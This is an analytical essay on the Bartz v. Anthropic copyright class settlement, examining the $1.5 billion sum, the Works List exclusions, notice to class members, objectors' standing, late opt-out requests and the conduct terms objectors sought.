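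There are good reasons for this leniency. Any probability a judge wrote down would be a guess, and a public estimate could damage the class's case if the settlement later collapsed. But without even a rough range, the order tells readers only that a trial was risky and that $3,109 exceeds the minimum. They have to trust that the discount matched the risk. The Ars Technica article *Judge: Anthropic's $1.5B settlement is being shoved “down the throat of authors”* reports that the Authors Guild gave a somewhat more specific defence, arguing that courts rarely grant the maximum when many works are at issue and that a trial could have taken years. This is a reason to doubt the $150,000 figure, but it doesn't rule out an award anywhere between $3,109 and $30,000.

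### What could Anthropic have paid?

However much a jury awarded, the class could collect only what Anthropic could pay. If Anthropic could have paid at most $3 billion, the class would have needed a 50% chance of winning that much for a trial to be worth as much, on average, as the $1.5 billion settlement. If it could have paid $5 billion, the class would have needed a 30% chance. Anthropic's finances may therefore have mattered more to the value of the case than the statutory maximum did.

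The best evidence from the time of the deal is Anthropic's petition to the Ninth Circuit, in which the company said that it operated at a loss and might be unable to post an appeal bond, the security that a losing defendant usually has to provide to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal. Without a bond, a huge verdict could have ruined the company before an appeals court reviewed it. Anthropic described the class certification as a "death-knell" that put it under enormous pressure to settle.

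Anthropic had reason to sound vulnerable, because it was trying to persuade the court to take the appeal. It also spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, but that assumed nearly seven million potential claims, about 14 times as many as the final list would support. Even so, damages for that list at the ordinary maximum would come to $14.5 billion, an enormous sum for a company that was losing money.

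The payment schedule suggests that cash was also a constraint in the negotiations. A company with $1.5 billion to spare would have had less need to pay in instalments over two years.

This pressure helped the authors up to a point. A company that fears for its survival will pay more than the claims are worth on average. Trial was approaching and Anthropic had not yet obtained a pause, so Story had some reason to wonder whether lawyers who held out longer could have got more money. But waiting was also risky for the class, because the Ninth Circuit could have granted the pause or agreed to review the certification at any moment, either of which would have removed much of the pressure on Anthropic.

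The capital Anthropic has raised since the settlement strengthens the complaint that the sum is small for the company. It also suggests that a large judgment might have been easier to collect than it seemed in August 2025.

Anthropic's later growth does not show that the lawyers settled for too little, given what they knew when they signed. The company was losing money and could just as well have failed, which would have left the class as one of many creditors. A richer defendant also does not automatically owe more. The model jury instruction mentions the profits that a defendant earned from the infringement, which are much harder to establish than its valuation. Jurors might well think, though, that it takes more money to deter a larger company.

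Martínez-Olguín listed changes in "a defendant's financial position" among the general risks of litigation and wrote nothing about Anthropic's own finances. One class member, Bond, wanted the court to approve the settlement but feared that Anthropic might be unable to pay even the agreed amount.

### The demand for a trial

An objector named Ruden wanted Judge Martínez-Olguín to make the two sides go to trial. The judge answered by quoting *Perkins v. LinkedIn* (2016), in which the same district court held that it could approve a settlement even if some class members "would prefer to go to trial despite those risks".

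She could not have granted the request anyway, because the two sides could still have negotiated another settlement if she had rejected this one. A rejection would also have revived the risks described above for everyone in the class, nearly all of whom had chosen not to leave.

Ruden could also have sought a trial by opting out and suing separately. The objection appears on the docket just before the preliminary approval in September 2025, which left more than four months to do so. John Carreyrou and others who left the class are now seeking up to $150,000 a work in their own lawsuits, Writer Beware reported. This option is a good answer to authors who had the money or the lawyers to sue. But an author with one book and neither of those could realistically get a trial only as part of the class, and the settlement ended that possibility.

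### Was piracy cheaper than a licence?

The judge did not separately answer Johnson's argument that it is cheaper to steal books than to license them. The tests for approving a settlement cover what the class receives and what it gives up, but not whether the payment will discourage other companies. Still, many authors cared more about this than about their own cheque, and some of the numbers in the case can be used to check the argument.

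Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic did not need a licence to train on books it had bought. Instead of pirating books, it could lawfully have bought and scanned a copy of each one, as it later did. Even if each copy had cost $30, the settlement costs Anthropic about a hundred times as much for each listed book. Most of the pirated files are not on the list. Spread over all seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded, many of them duplicates, $1.5 billion comes to about $214 each, still well above the price of most books.

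Piracy had advantages that these figures don't include. Anthropic got its library years before it began to buy and scan books in bulk, and in a fast-moving industry the time may have been worth more than the books. A company deciding whether to copy illegally would also consider its chances of getting caught. The authors learned about LibGen and PiLiMi only through the lawsuit. If a company expected to pay $3,109 a book if it was successfully sued, and thought the chance of that was one in ten, its expected cost would be about $311 a book. That is more than the price of a book, but it could easily be less than the price of a licence.

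A licence is the right comparison only if AI companies need permission to train on books, which the settlement doesn't decide. If higher courts agree with Alsup that training on purchased books is fair use, Johnson is wrong about the economics, because Anthropic paid far more for the pirated books than it would have paid in a shop. If they decide that companies do need permission, the proper benchmark is what authors and publishers could have charged for it, which might be more than $3,109 a book.

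## Why were some pirated books left out?

The settlement pays nothing for most of the books that Anthropic pirated. The company downloaded about seven million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, but the Works List has only 482,460 entries. In the Northern District of California's final order, Martínez-Olguín named 29 objectors who wanted a wider class or a longer list, more than had complained about the money. She answered that people outside the class had no standing to object, and that owners of unlisted books could still sue Anthropic. Both points are correct, but the right to sue is worth little to most of the owners who have it. She also left it unclear what happens when several books share one registration.

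### From seven million files to 482,460 works

The seven million files contain far fewer different books. Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's catalogue with their LibGen files so that they would download only what they lacked, but many duplicates got through. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, for example, appeared once in LibGen and twice in PiLiMi. Neither side had counted the duplicates when Alsup certified the class. If there were five million different works, as Anthropic's lawyers assumed, the list covers about one in ten.

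To qualify under the class definition, a book had to meet four conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It has an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number.
- Someone registered its copyright with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
- That registration came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of first publication.

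The definition also left out Anthropic's directors and staff, district court employees and federal agency personnel. Some federal employees objected to this.

Anthropic downloaded LibGen in June 2021 and PiLiMi in July 2022, so an owner who learned of the settlement in 2025 could no longer register a book in time. The Association of American Publishers said that any work published or registered after July 2022 is outside the class. This rule is slightly too strict, because a book published in June 2022 and registered that August would have met the three-month condition. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives a slightly later date for the last download, 10 August 2022.

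Alsup certified the class on condition that the plaintiffs file a list of the books, and he explained in the Northern District of California's certification order how they could make one. Anthropic had downloaded the pirates' catalogues as well as their books. Each row of LibGen's catalogue gave a book's title, author, publisher, ISBN and hash, a short code computed from the file to identify it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could use the ISBN to find the book's copyright registration. They had to drop empty files and correct wrong titles, and only books with complete information could stay on the list.

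The catalogues contained mistakes, though apparently not many. LibGen's users had posted about one complaint for every 400 books. Ben Zhao, the plaintiffs' expert, proposed a check that did not depend on the catalogues. His program computes a hash for every sentence of ten words or more in a known book, then looks for the same hashes in the pirated file.

The list had about 465,000 books in early September 2025 and grew to 482,460 later that month. Ars Technica's article *Judge* quotes the Authors Guild attributing the drop from seven million to duplicates, foreign editions, unregistered works and books that failed the other conditions. Neither the certification order nor the final order shows how many books each condition removed.

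At preliminary approval, Alsup added a sentence to the class definition: "only works included on the Works List are in the Class." Without it, a book could have met all four conditions and still been missing from the list. Its owner might have received no letter and no money, and Anthropic could have argued in a later lawsuit that the settlement had ended the owner's claim. The new sentence excluded such books from the class, which protected their owners from that argument.

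### Why the class had these limits

Alsup chose conditions that would let one jury decide very many claims. The book number links a pirated file to the book's copyright registration. A title and author's name can't always do this, because abridged and annotated editions of a classic can share both but be separate copyrighted works.

The five-year limit comes from section 410(c) of the Copyright Act. If an owner registers a book within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the registration certificate are true, including the owner's name. Anthropic could have challenged individual certificates, but the plaintiffs would not have had to start by proving who owned each book.

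The condition about the download date comes from section 412, which denies owners statutory damages and legal fees for infringement that began before they registered, unless they registered within three months of publication. Because of this condition, everyone in the class could claim statutory damages, and Alsup noted that this avoided a conflict with owners who could claim only their actual losses. He cited *In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases* (2011), in which the federal appeals court in New York rejected a settlement with freelance writers because the same representatives had negotiated for registered and unregistered works, and the unregistered ones had received worse terms.

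The five-year limit excluded some books with claims as valuable as those on the list. A book published in 2005 and registered in 2015, for example, was still registered before the 2021 download, so statutory damages were available. The only difference is that a judge may decide how much weight to give the registration certificate.

These were reasons to limit a trial, but a settlement can cover more works. In *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* (2010), an earlier stage of the freelance writers' case, the Supreme Court held that federal courts have the power to approve a settlement that includes unregistered works. Anthropic and the authors could have agreed to include unregistered books in this settlement.

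Money was the obstacle to including more books. Lea Victoria Bishop, a law professor, suggested that the excluded foreign works could number more than two million, according to Authors Alliance. At the agreed $3,000 for each work above 500,000, adding two million would have cost Anthropic almost $6 billion. Splitting the existing fund among all the works instead would have reduced the payment to about $600 a book before fees. Owners on the list would have received less than the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 so that the fund could pay people who could not have claimed statutory damages at all.

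### Who was left out

Many authors learned only from the settlement that their publishers had never registered their books, in some cases despite a contract that required it. Six of the nine novels by Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware made the list. Two were not in LibGen, and one was in LibGen, but her publisher had failed to register it. Another author, whose first publisher registered two books but not three others, wrote that the publisher should "send me that $3000 to make up for the $4500 they lost me" (quoted by Writer Beware). The $3,000 is the publisher's half of the payments for the two registered books.

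Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that at least one publisher, Macmillan, promised to pay authors what they would have received if it had registered their books. Macmillan first has to find out which of those books Anthropic downloaded, but only LibGen's contents are publicly searchable. If a contract required the publisher to register the book, the author may have a better claim against the publisher than against Anthropic, since the loss, the author's share of about $3,000, is easy to calculate.

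Self-published authors were responsible for registering their own books, but many had seen no need to, since US copyright exists as soon as a work is written down and Amazon sells unregistered books too. Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, said Bishop's challenge to the registration rule would interest the many independent authors who had asked the organisation about the settlement. Two other objectors, Tombs and Leahy, complained that the ISBN requirement excluded journal articles.

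Eight Italian publishers also objected, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Bollati Boringhieri. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser counted them among the objectors who wanted to drop the registration requirement. Some of those objectors called the requirement unfair to foreign authors, whose works US law may protect without registration. Their complaint is reasonable, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars its members from requiring registration or other formalities to protect foreign works. An Italian publisher therefore had little reason to register an Italian-language novel in Washington.

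Class counsel answered this poorly in their March draft, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. They wrote that the definition did not exclude foreign or independent authors because "any author or publisher can register their work", but by then it was more than three years too late to register a book for this settlement. Martínez-Olguín left that sentence out of her order and relied instead on Alsup's reasons for the rule, which explain why registration made the case manageable but do not address whether the rule was fair to foreign owners.

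### Who may object

Only class members have standing, or the legal right, to object to a class settlement. Martínez-Olguín struck every objection from anyone else, citing *In re Cathode Ray Tube Antitrust Litigation* (2020), a decision of the same district court.

The court had already applied this rule to Bishop. She asked for 15 minutes to speak at the final hearing and for permission to use visual aids. In an order of 8 April 2026, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused because she was not a class member. Bishop had described herself as "an improperly excluded class member", arguing that the class should have included people like her.

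People outside the class can't object to the settlement, even to argue that they should have been included, because it takes nothing from them. Bishop can still bring any claim she had against Anthropic. If outsiders could block a settlement, they could delay payments to class members over terms that don't bind the outsiders.

The rule's drawback is that a knowledgeable outsider may notice problems that class members miss. Much of Bishop's criticism was about the treatment of authors inside the class. In *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Bishop wrote that the $1.5 billion "belongs to authors" and argued that the distribution plan favoured publishers. In the final order, the judge still answered Bishop's complaint about the special master, though not obliged to.

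The court also could not reject every objection to the list for lack of standing, because an author with six books on the list and one left off is a class member. Class counsel's draft said that "individuals" had no standing to object about unlisted works, which would have covered that author too. Martínez-Olguín changed "individuals" to "non-class members". Her answer to class members was that they had kept their claims over the unlisted books.

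### What is a preserved claim worth?

The value of an unlisted book's claim depends mostly on when its owner registered it and where the book first came out.

| Unlisted book | Must the owner register before suing? | Statutory damages and legal fees available? |
|---|---|---|
| Met all the conditions, but missing from the list | Already registered | Yes |
| Registered before the download, but more than five years after publication | Already registered | Yes |
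| US book registered too late | Already registered | No |
| US book never registered | Yes | No |
| Foreign book never registered | No | No |

Exclusion may be an advantage for the owners of books in the first two rows. They can seek the same statutory damages as people who opted out, and they did not have to meet a deadline to keep that right. They still need a lawyer willing to take the case.

An owner of an unregistered US book is much worse off. Section 411(a) requires registration before a lawsuit over a US work, and the Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that the Copyright Office must act on the application before the owner can sue. Registering now would let the owner sue, but not for statutory damages, because eligibility for those under section 412 depends on when the infringement began.

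Foreign works are exempt from section 411(a) but not from section 412. Garzanti could sue over an Italian novel without registering it, provided the book did not come out in the United States at the same time. It would still have to prove its actual losses, or Anthropic's profits from the infringement, and pay its own lawyers. Bishop was right that foreign owners don't need registration to sue, but their claims aren't necessarily worth as much as those on the list.

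Actual losses may be tiny. Alsup suggested that the price Anthropic later paid for a print copy would be evidence of what it owed for a pirated one. Profits are also hard to prove, since Anthropic says that neither pirated collection was in the training data of its commercial models. Just filing a federal lawsuit costs about $400, so very few authors will sue alone to recover the price of a book.

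An owner's best hope of getting more money would be a ruling that AI companies need permission to train on books. Alsup ruled that they don't, but his ruling does not bind people outside the class, so they could ask another judge to decide. If they won, they could ask for the licence fee that Anthropic should have paid. A publisher with thousands of unlisted titles might find this worth trying. A new class action would be harder than the first, because unregistered books lack the presumption of ownership that registration provides.

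A copyright owner can also bring a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the Copyright Office, which is cheaper than going to court. The Board can award up to $7,500 for a work that was registered too late for statutory damages in court. But the accused party can refuse to take part, and Anthropic would have good reason to refuse.

Owners of unlisted books get one benefit from the settlement without giving anything up, because Anthropic must destroy the pirated files of their books too. They might otherwise have sued for that, among other things.

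Under section 507(b), an owner must sue within three years of when the claim arises. The Ninth Circuit counts from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. Alsup described the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads publicly on 23 June 2025, so an owner with no earlier reason for suspicion should have until June 2028. Anthropic could argue that the August 2024 lawsuit was warning enough, which would make the deadline August 2027. If the three years ran from the copying instead, they would have ended in June 2024 for LibGen books, two months before the authors sued Anthropic, and in July 2025 for PiLiMi books.

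On either date, a suit filed in 2026 would be in time. The Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) that an owner who sues in time under this approach can recover for older infringements too. However, the Court only assumed the approach was correct, so owners who wait take some risk.

A class action can also pause the time limit for class members to file their own lawsuits. This should help owners whose books met the conditions but were missing from the list, because they belonged to the class until Alsup narrowed it. It probably does not help owners of unregistered books.

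### Several books under one registration

Victoria Pinder had registered her books, but they were not counted separately because more than 40 of them share one registration number, and the Works List counts each number as one work. She wrote that the settlement had "collapsed" them into a single claim, although Anthropic had downloaded the books themselves (quoted by Authors Alliance). Courthouse News Service reported that a class member made the same complaint about group registrations at the May hearing.

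Pinder had a serious argument, because statutory damages are due for each work and one registration can cover many works. Under the Copyright Office's rules, every work in a group registration is treated as separately registered. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld separate damages for about 2,700 photographs that a company had registered as parts of larger databases. At trial, Pinder could have asked for 40 awards. Anthropic might have replied that her books formed a single compilation, for which the statute allows only one award, but novels sold separately do not look much like a compilation.

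Her loss depends on how much the settlement releases. If it releases only the one book whose title and ISBN appear on the list, she receives about $3,000 for that book and can sue over the others. She registered the others, and if she did so in time, she could claim statutory damages, which would total $30,000 for 40 books at the ordinary minimum. If the release covers everything under the registration number, she gives up all her claims for about $78 a book before fees, well below even the $200 minimum for innocent infringement.

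The final order supports both readings. Martínez-Olguín included challenges to "the treatment of group registrations" among the objections that the release does not affect, because only works on the list are in the class. She also wrote that owners keep their claims over unlisted works. This reasoning answers Pinder's objection only if her other books are unlisted and she can still sue over them.

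But in a footnote about another class member, Houghton, the judge accepted class counsel's explanation that the registration number is the unique identifier for each work. The administrator's "Unique IDs", which are only claim-filing numbers, had confused Houghton. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser had gone further in their brief, writing that if an ISBN and a registration number identify different works, the registration number decides which work is in the class. Anthropic could argue from this that a listed number brings in every book registered under it.

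The narrower release fits the order better because the judge gave it as her reason for overruling the objection, while the footnote dealt with how to count works and identify claims. But she never said directly that Pinder may sue over the remaining books, and class members with group registrations had to decide whether to opt out five months before she ruled. She kept jurisdiction over the interpretation of the settlement, so one of those class members could ask her to decide this before filing a new lawsuit.

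## Were copyright holders given fair warning and a fair hearing?

A class settlement binds members who do nothing, so a judge first has to make sure they had a real chance to act. Rule 23(e)(1) requires notice "in a reasonable manner" to all class members the settlement would bind, but it doesn't require that every one of them receive it. Courts ask for the best notice practicable, and Martínez-Olguín found in the Northern District of California's final order that the notice to this class met that standard.

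Between them, class members Werner, Hampton, Chakanga and Story complained that the notice reached too few people, steered recipients towards filing claims and left them too little time. Their complaint about steering was stronger than the one about reach, because Alsup had found the same fault in class counsel's drafts.

### Who got a letter

Anthropic had no list of the people whose books it had pirated. The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, built one from the records of the Authors Guild, other writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and sellers such as Amazon. It then sent letters and emails to nearly 600,000 potential class members. JND also placed notices in publications including *Publishers Weekly*, *The Atlantic* and *La Presse*, and sent a press release to about 5,000 media outlets. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser reported more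 than 100 million online advertising impressions and over a million visitors to the settlement website by 19 March 2026.

The final order has two sets of figures for the letters and emails:

| | Potential class members | Books linked to them |
|---|---|---|
| JND sent a notice | 594,945 | 482,374 (99.98% of the list) |
| The notice did not come back as undeliverable | 506,194 | 480,114 (99.5% of the list) |

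Martínez-Olguín compared the second row with a guideline from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, which considers it reasonable for a notice campaign to reach 70% to 95% of class members. She wrote that the notice was "within" that range. The only percentage she gave was 99.5%, which is above the range and counts books rather than class members. The notice reached 506,194 of 594,945 class members, or about 85%, so her conclusion was right.

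The percentage of books is higher because a book counts as reached if a notice got to anyone linked to it. A book still counts if the publisher's letter arrived but the author's came back undelivered. Notices to about 89,000 potential class members came back.

Even 85% is approximate. JND's list left out any owners JND hadn't identified, and it probably included some people who held no rights. Some letters that weren't returned may also have gone unread.

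An author who did not receive the notice could still be paid if the publisher filed a claim and named the author as a co-owner. Such an author was more likely to lose the chance to opt out of the class than to lose payment. JND also wrote to co-owners who had not filed claims themselves, but one such notice in the court's record is dated 29 April 2026, eleven weeks after the opt-out deadline.

### Alsup's corrections

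Alsup had approved the notice plan in the autumn of 2025 and ordered changes to the wording. On 18 November, in his *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he complained that class counsel had not made all of them. The settlement agreement required the same details from owners whether they wanted to leave the class or rejoin it, but the notice demanded them only from those leaving. He wrote that this made it "hard to get out but easy to get back in". He listed further corrections, said they were final and asked that they not be argued with.

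Two days later, he addressed the website and the draft email in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025). He wrote that "the entire process engineered by class counsel is steered toward submitting claims" and away from opting out. He thought people who went straight to the online claim form would probably never realise they could opt out. He told counsel to take the form down at once and gave them until 7:30 a.m. on 25 November to rebuild the site.

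| What Alsup found | What he ordered |
|---|---|
| A prominent website button for filing a claim and none for opting out | Buttons for both, but only after an explanation of all four options |
| An online claim form, but no online opt-out form, although counsel had promised one | An opt-out form as easy to use as the claim form |
| A draft email that began by suggesting the reader might be owed money | The neutral title of the full notice |
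| A section of the email headed "How do I benefit?" | Removal of the section |
| A website answer telling class members not to contact the court, over a month after he had ordered a change | Removal until the site carried the approved text |

Class counsel asked for more time to send the notices, and Alsup gave them one extra week, until 1 December. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline* (2025), he added that the court did not "need to nor want to see the notice again" and told counsel to make the changes and send it to the class.

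Martínez-Olguín later cited these orders against the objectors, treating Alsup's criticism of the drafts as evidence that the final notice was sound. She overruled the complaint about steering because the court had "reviewed the notice in detail multiple times" and given class counsel "precise directives".

That follows only if class counsel did what Alsup told them. He had already caught them failing to make changes he ordered, and he chose not to check the final version. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) summarises a reply in which Chakanga made a similar point, that Alsup had ordered equal treatment of claiming and opting out but never found that counsel had achieved it. Martínez-Olguín may have accepted part of this. In their draft of the final order, class counsel credited the notice with giving "equal dignity" to the two options, and she cut that phrase.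 She found that JND had carried out the notice plan sufficiently, but she did not review Alsup's November changes one by one.

The objectors' argument was also incomplete, because Chakanga's reply, as Authors Alliance describes it, doesn't identify any change that counsel failed to make before the notices went out. Alsup had also blocked the email until counsel fixed it, so the steering he described mainly affected people who had used the website by 20 November. They had claimed fewer than a fifth of the books by December, and they were due to receive the corrected notice about two months before the opt-out deadline.

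According to Authors Alliance, Hampton objected that the notice misled class members into thinking they had to accept the settlement or "get nothing". Martínez-Olguín replied that the notice gave the range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 a work. This is a good answer, because anyone who read the range could see that a lawsuit might bring in far more than the settlement's $3,000. Neither the range nor the lawyers' own brief helped class members judge how likely that was.

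### Enough time, and enough information?

Under the district court's guidance for class settlements, class members should have at least 35 days to opt out or object. Class counsel counted 56, which implies a start on 15 December. A class member whose letter went out on 1 December had 70 days. Both periods included Christmas, but the number of days still gave Hampton and Chakanga little basis for an objection.

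Objectors also complained about how little of the court record class members could read in that time. Thousands of pages of evidence and legal argument from the fair use and class certification disputes remained under seal until 21 January 2026, eight days before the deadline then in force and 19 days before the final, extended deadline. Chakanga argued that the sealed record and the holiday timing together made the opt-out process defective, and relied on *Avery v. TEKsystems*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided on 28 January. Martínez-Olguín did not discuss that case.

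The settlement website also lacked Alsup's fair use order, which explained why Anthropic might owe money for the pirated library and not for the training. Its *Important Documents* page lists his class certification order and preliminary approval opinion, but not that ruling. James Bartolomei, a lawyer for four objectors, told the judge at the May hearing that class members needed the fair use order to choose between the settlement and a lawsuit.

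She answered that all three rulings were on the court's website and gave class members an "ample factual basis" for a decision. That is enough for most people, because notice has to explain the case and the choices, and few authors would have read thousands of pages of exhibits before deciding about one book. Class counsel should still have included the fair use order, since adding it would have taken almost no effort.

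The sealed evidence mattered more to anyone seriously considering a lawsuit, because it could have helped them judge whether a jury would find Anthropic's copying wilful. It could also have helped objectors show that $3,000 was too little.

Bartolomei asked for 35 more days to opt out. He told the judge that this would not cost anyone who had filed a claim any money, Courthouse News Service reported. This wasn't quite true, because an opt-out also ends the co-owners' payment for the book, and by then owners had claimed almost 93% of the books. A new opt-out period could have cost some publishers and co-authors money they had already claimed, and it would have delayed payment for everyone else.

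### Objections that other authors could not read

The court clerk sealed many of the objections, although the objectors had not formally asked for this. Class counsel noted the sealing in their March draft, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, and agreed that class members should be able to read the objections. But the draft would have given the clerk until 14 days after final approval to unseal them, when reading them could no longer affect the decision.

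Bishop, the law professor whom the court would not treat as a class member, asked for the objections to be unsealed sooner. Class counsel did not oppose the request, and Martínez-Olguín granted it on 8 April, two months after the deadline for opting out and objecting. Other class members therefore had to decide whether to do either without seeing the objectors' arguments, unless an objector had published them elsewhere. Authors Alliance later reported that at least six filings still appeared to be sealed, including Bishop's own first objection.

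The judge also disclosed on 8 April that the court had found more objections, which had arrived earlier in the year but were not yet on the docket. She moved the hearing from 23 April to 14 May so that staff could process them, and gave class counsel two days to file any objections they had received that were missing from the docket.

Class counsel already knew of at least one. In March they had mentioned a letter from Robert Jacobson and argued that his objection was "invalid" because it was not on the docket. In their revised draft of 30 April, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, they asked the judge to reject five more filings on procedural grounds as well as on the merits:

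- Ifeld and Johnson had emailed their objections to the administrator instead of sending them to the court.
- Leonard had objected on 1 April, seven weeks late.
- Pinder had objected on 9 April and had not sent the objection to the court.
- Bishop's second objection was late, and she was not a class member.

Some objectors complained that the authors' lawyers were trying to shut them out, according to Ars Technica. Martínez-Olguín refused to reject on procedural grounds any objection that was on the docket by 14 May. She explained that the court had been slow to docket some objections, and that class counsel had known of others but "elected not to file them on the record".

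This was generous to Leonard and Pinder, whose lateness had nothing to do with the court's delays. The judge still overruled or struck every objection for other reasons, but it meant that Pinder's complaint about group registrations, one of the more serious ones, was properly before her.

### Two minutes each

At the hearing on 14 May, each objector had two minutes to speak, though Bishop had requested 15. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), a second post under that title, names seven objectors who spoke for themselves.

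Most of them repeated points from their written objections. Matthew Chase said the Works List failed authors who had registered books under pen names in the way the Copyright Office recommends. Natasha Grace asked for a procedure for authors to submit titles they thought had been wrongly left off the list. Jacobson argued that nobody could tell whether $3,000 was proportionate without knowing how Anthropic had used each book in training.

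Class counsel again argued that outsiders' wish to join showed how good the settlement was. That wish is some evidence against the claim that the payment was absurdly low, but not against the complaint that the list was unfair.

Martínez-Olguín did not rule that day. Ars Technica reported that she wanted to better understand why class members were objecting and opting out. The other accounts suggest a narrower concern. Claims Journal's *Judge Considers Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Settlement of Authors’ Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she asked for more detail on issues including lawyers' fees and payments to the lead plaintiffs, and Authors Alliance found that most of her questions were about fees and costs. She said short orders might follow as early as the next day, but the final ruling took another 67 days.

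Two minutes is very little time to argue about a $1.5 billion settlement, but the objectors' main opportunity was in writing, and several used it twice. Pinder and Chakanga, for example, replied to class counsel's revised draft before the hearing, and the judge cited both replies in her order. A bigger weakness is that she did not answer some of the objectors' points. She named Chase and Grace among those whose objections to the Works List she overruled, but wrote nothing about pen names or Grace's proposed procedure.

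### Three late requests to leave

Some class members asked to opt out after the 9 February deadline. In March, class counsel took the view that the settlement plan and schedule did not allow late opt-outs. But a court may extend the deadline for a class member who shows "excusable neglect", as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in the *Volkswagen "Clean Diesel"* litigation (2018), the decision that Martínez-Olguín cited.

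The phrase covers more than events outside a person's control. In *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the harm to the other side, the length of the delay and its effect on the case, the reason for it, and whether the person acted in good faith. The Ninth Circuit adapted this test to class actions in *Silber v. Mabon* (1994), a case about an investor whose notice arrived after the opt-out deadline. It held that notice can be adequate even if someone doesn't get it in time, but that the judge should then consider letting that person opt out late. Among other things, the judge should consider when the notice arrived, who was responsible for the delay, how quickly the person acted afterwards, and whether a late exit would disturb the settlement.

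Martínez-Olguín relied on several of these factors without listing them. She allowed two late requests from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who wrote *Like Water for Chocolate*, and Esquivel's nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. She refused one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills.

| | Castells | Esquivel | Passman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known sign of awareness | Heard from Esquivel, by 12 February | Heard from a friend on 10 February | Asked his publisher about the settlement on 17 April |
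| Notice | Said he never received one | Said it arrived around 3 March, in a language she could not understand | JND mailed notices on 1 December, 9 March and 29 April |
| Request to opt out | 16 February | 30 March | 30 June |
| Days after the deadline | 7 | 49 | 141 |
| Reason for the delay | No notice | A stroke, and no Spanish translation | None that the judge accepted |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

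Castells had the easiest case. He spoke to a lawyer within two days of Esquivel learning about the settlement, and he sent his request four days later. The judge saw no reason to hold a delay of a few days against him.

Esquivel took much longer. She spoke to the lawyer on the same day as Castells, but then had a stroke and couldn't submit a request until the end of March. She also said she had not received the notice in Spanish. This is plausible, since the settlement website lists a French translation of the agreement but no Spanish one. The exception exists for delays like hers, where someone starts to act promptly and then falls seriously ill.

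Passman's case was weaker on almost every point. JND had sent the notices to the address on his California State Bar profile, and none came back. One was stamped as received on 13 May. If that was when he first learned of his rights, he waited 48 days, exactly as long as Esquivel did after hearing from her friend. But his message to his publisher showed that he knew about the settlement by 17 April, 74 days before he asked to leave. The judge mentioned no illness or language barrier that could explain his wait. The parties had also argued for final approval in the meantime, and she thought such a late exit would undermine the settlement's finality. Passman had asked her to treat his filing as an objection if he could not opt out, but she rejected that as late too.

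She also refused seven other late requests because the requesters had not shown excusable neglect. Helping individuals who explained their delay was a more limited remedy than the new opt-out period Bartolomei wanted, but it could help only people who learned of the settlement before the case ended. Owners among the 15% whose notices came back may have learned of it later or not at all, and the settlement binds them too.

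Anthropic had opposed Esquivel's and Castells's requests to leave. Class counsel also provisionally opposed them, because the two had not shown that the other owners of their six books agreed. Esquivel replied that the notice didn't require the other owners' consent, since one owner's decision to leave takes the others out too. Martínez-Olguín let them leave without addressing whether they needed that consent, so any co-owner who had claimed a payment for one of those books stood to lose the payment.

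## What did objectors attack besides the sum?

Some objectors wanted the settlement to change what Anthropic does with books. Others objected to the legal claims authors give up or the share publishers take. Martínez-Olguín answered each complaint in a few sentences. Her answers about Anthropic's conduct and the claims authors give up are mostly sound. But she didn't address the main objection to the publishers' share, and in September 2026 authors discovered that some publishers had claimed the full payment for books whose authors expected half.

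### Models, licences and scanned books

Story and Burke-Garcia asked for a licensing scheme, Stewart wanted Anthropic's models to name their sources, Hale wanted the company to delete its models, and DesJardins wanted it to stop training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín listed these requests in the Northern District of California's final order, mistakenly attributing Stewart's to Story, and replied that they went beyond the settlement.

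That is true of any request for a better term, so it doesn't explain why the settlement was adequate without these terms. It is more useful to ask what the class could have won at trial. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, so if the class had won its claim over the pirated library, the judge could have ordered Anthropic to destroy it, as the settlement does. The judge would have had little basis for an order about the models or the scans, because Alsup had ruled that training and scanning were fair use. Hale and DesJardins would first have needed an appeals court to reverse him. Class counsel cited his ruling in their draft, and Martínez-Olguín's answer would have been stronger if she had kept that point.

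The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files and all copies of them, but it also states that the company "will not delete any scanned copies of the works". Anthropic can therefore keep a book in its library if it also bought and scanned it. Blizine (2026), a website that reposted a news report on the objections, quotes a writer with two listed works who wanted every form of every work destroyed, because authors couldn't know how Anthropic had obtained theirs. The two sides had agreed that every listed book came from LibGen or PiLiMi, which answers part of the objection. But the writer still can't find out whether Anthropic also has a scan.

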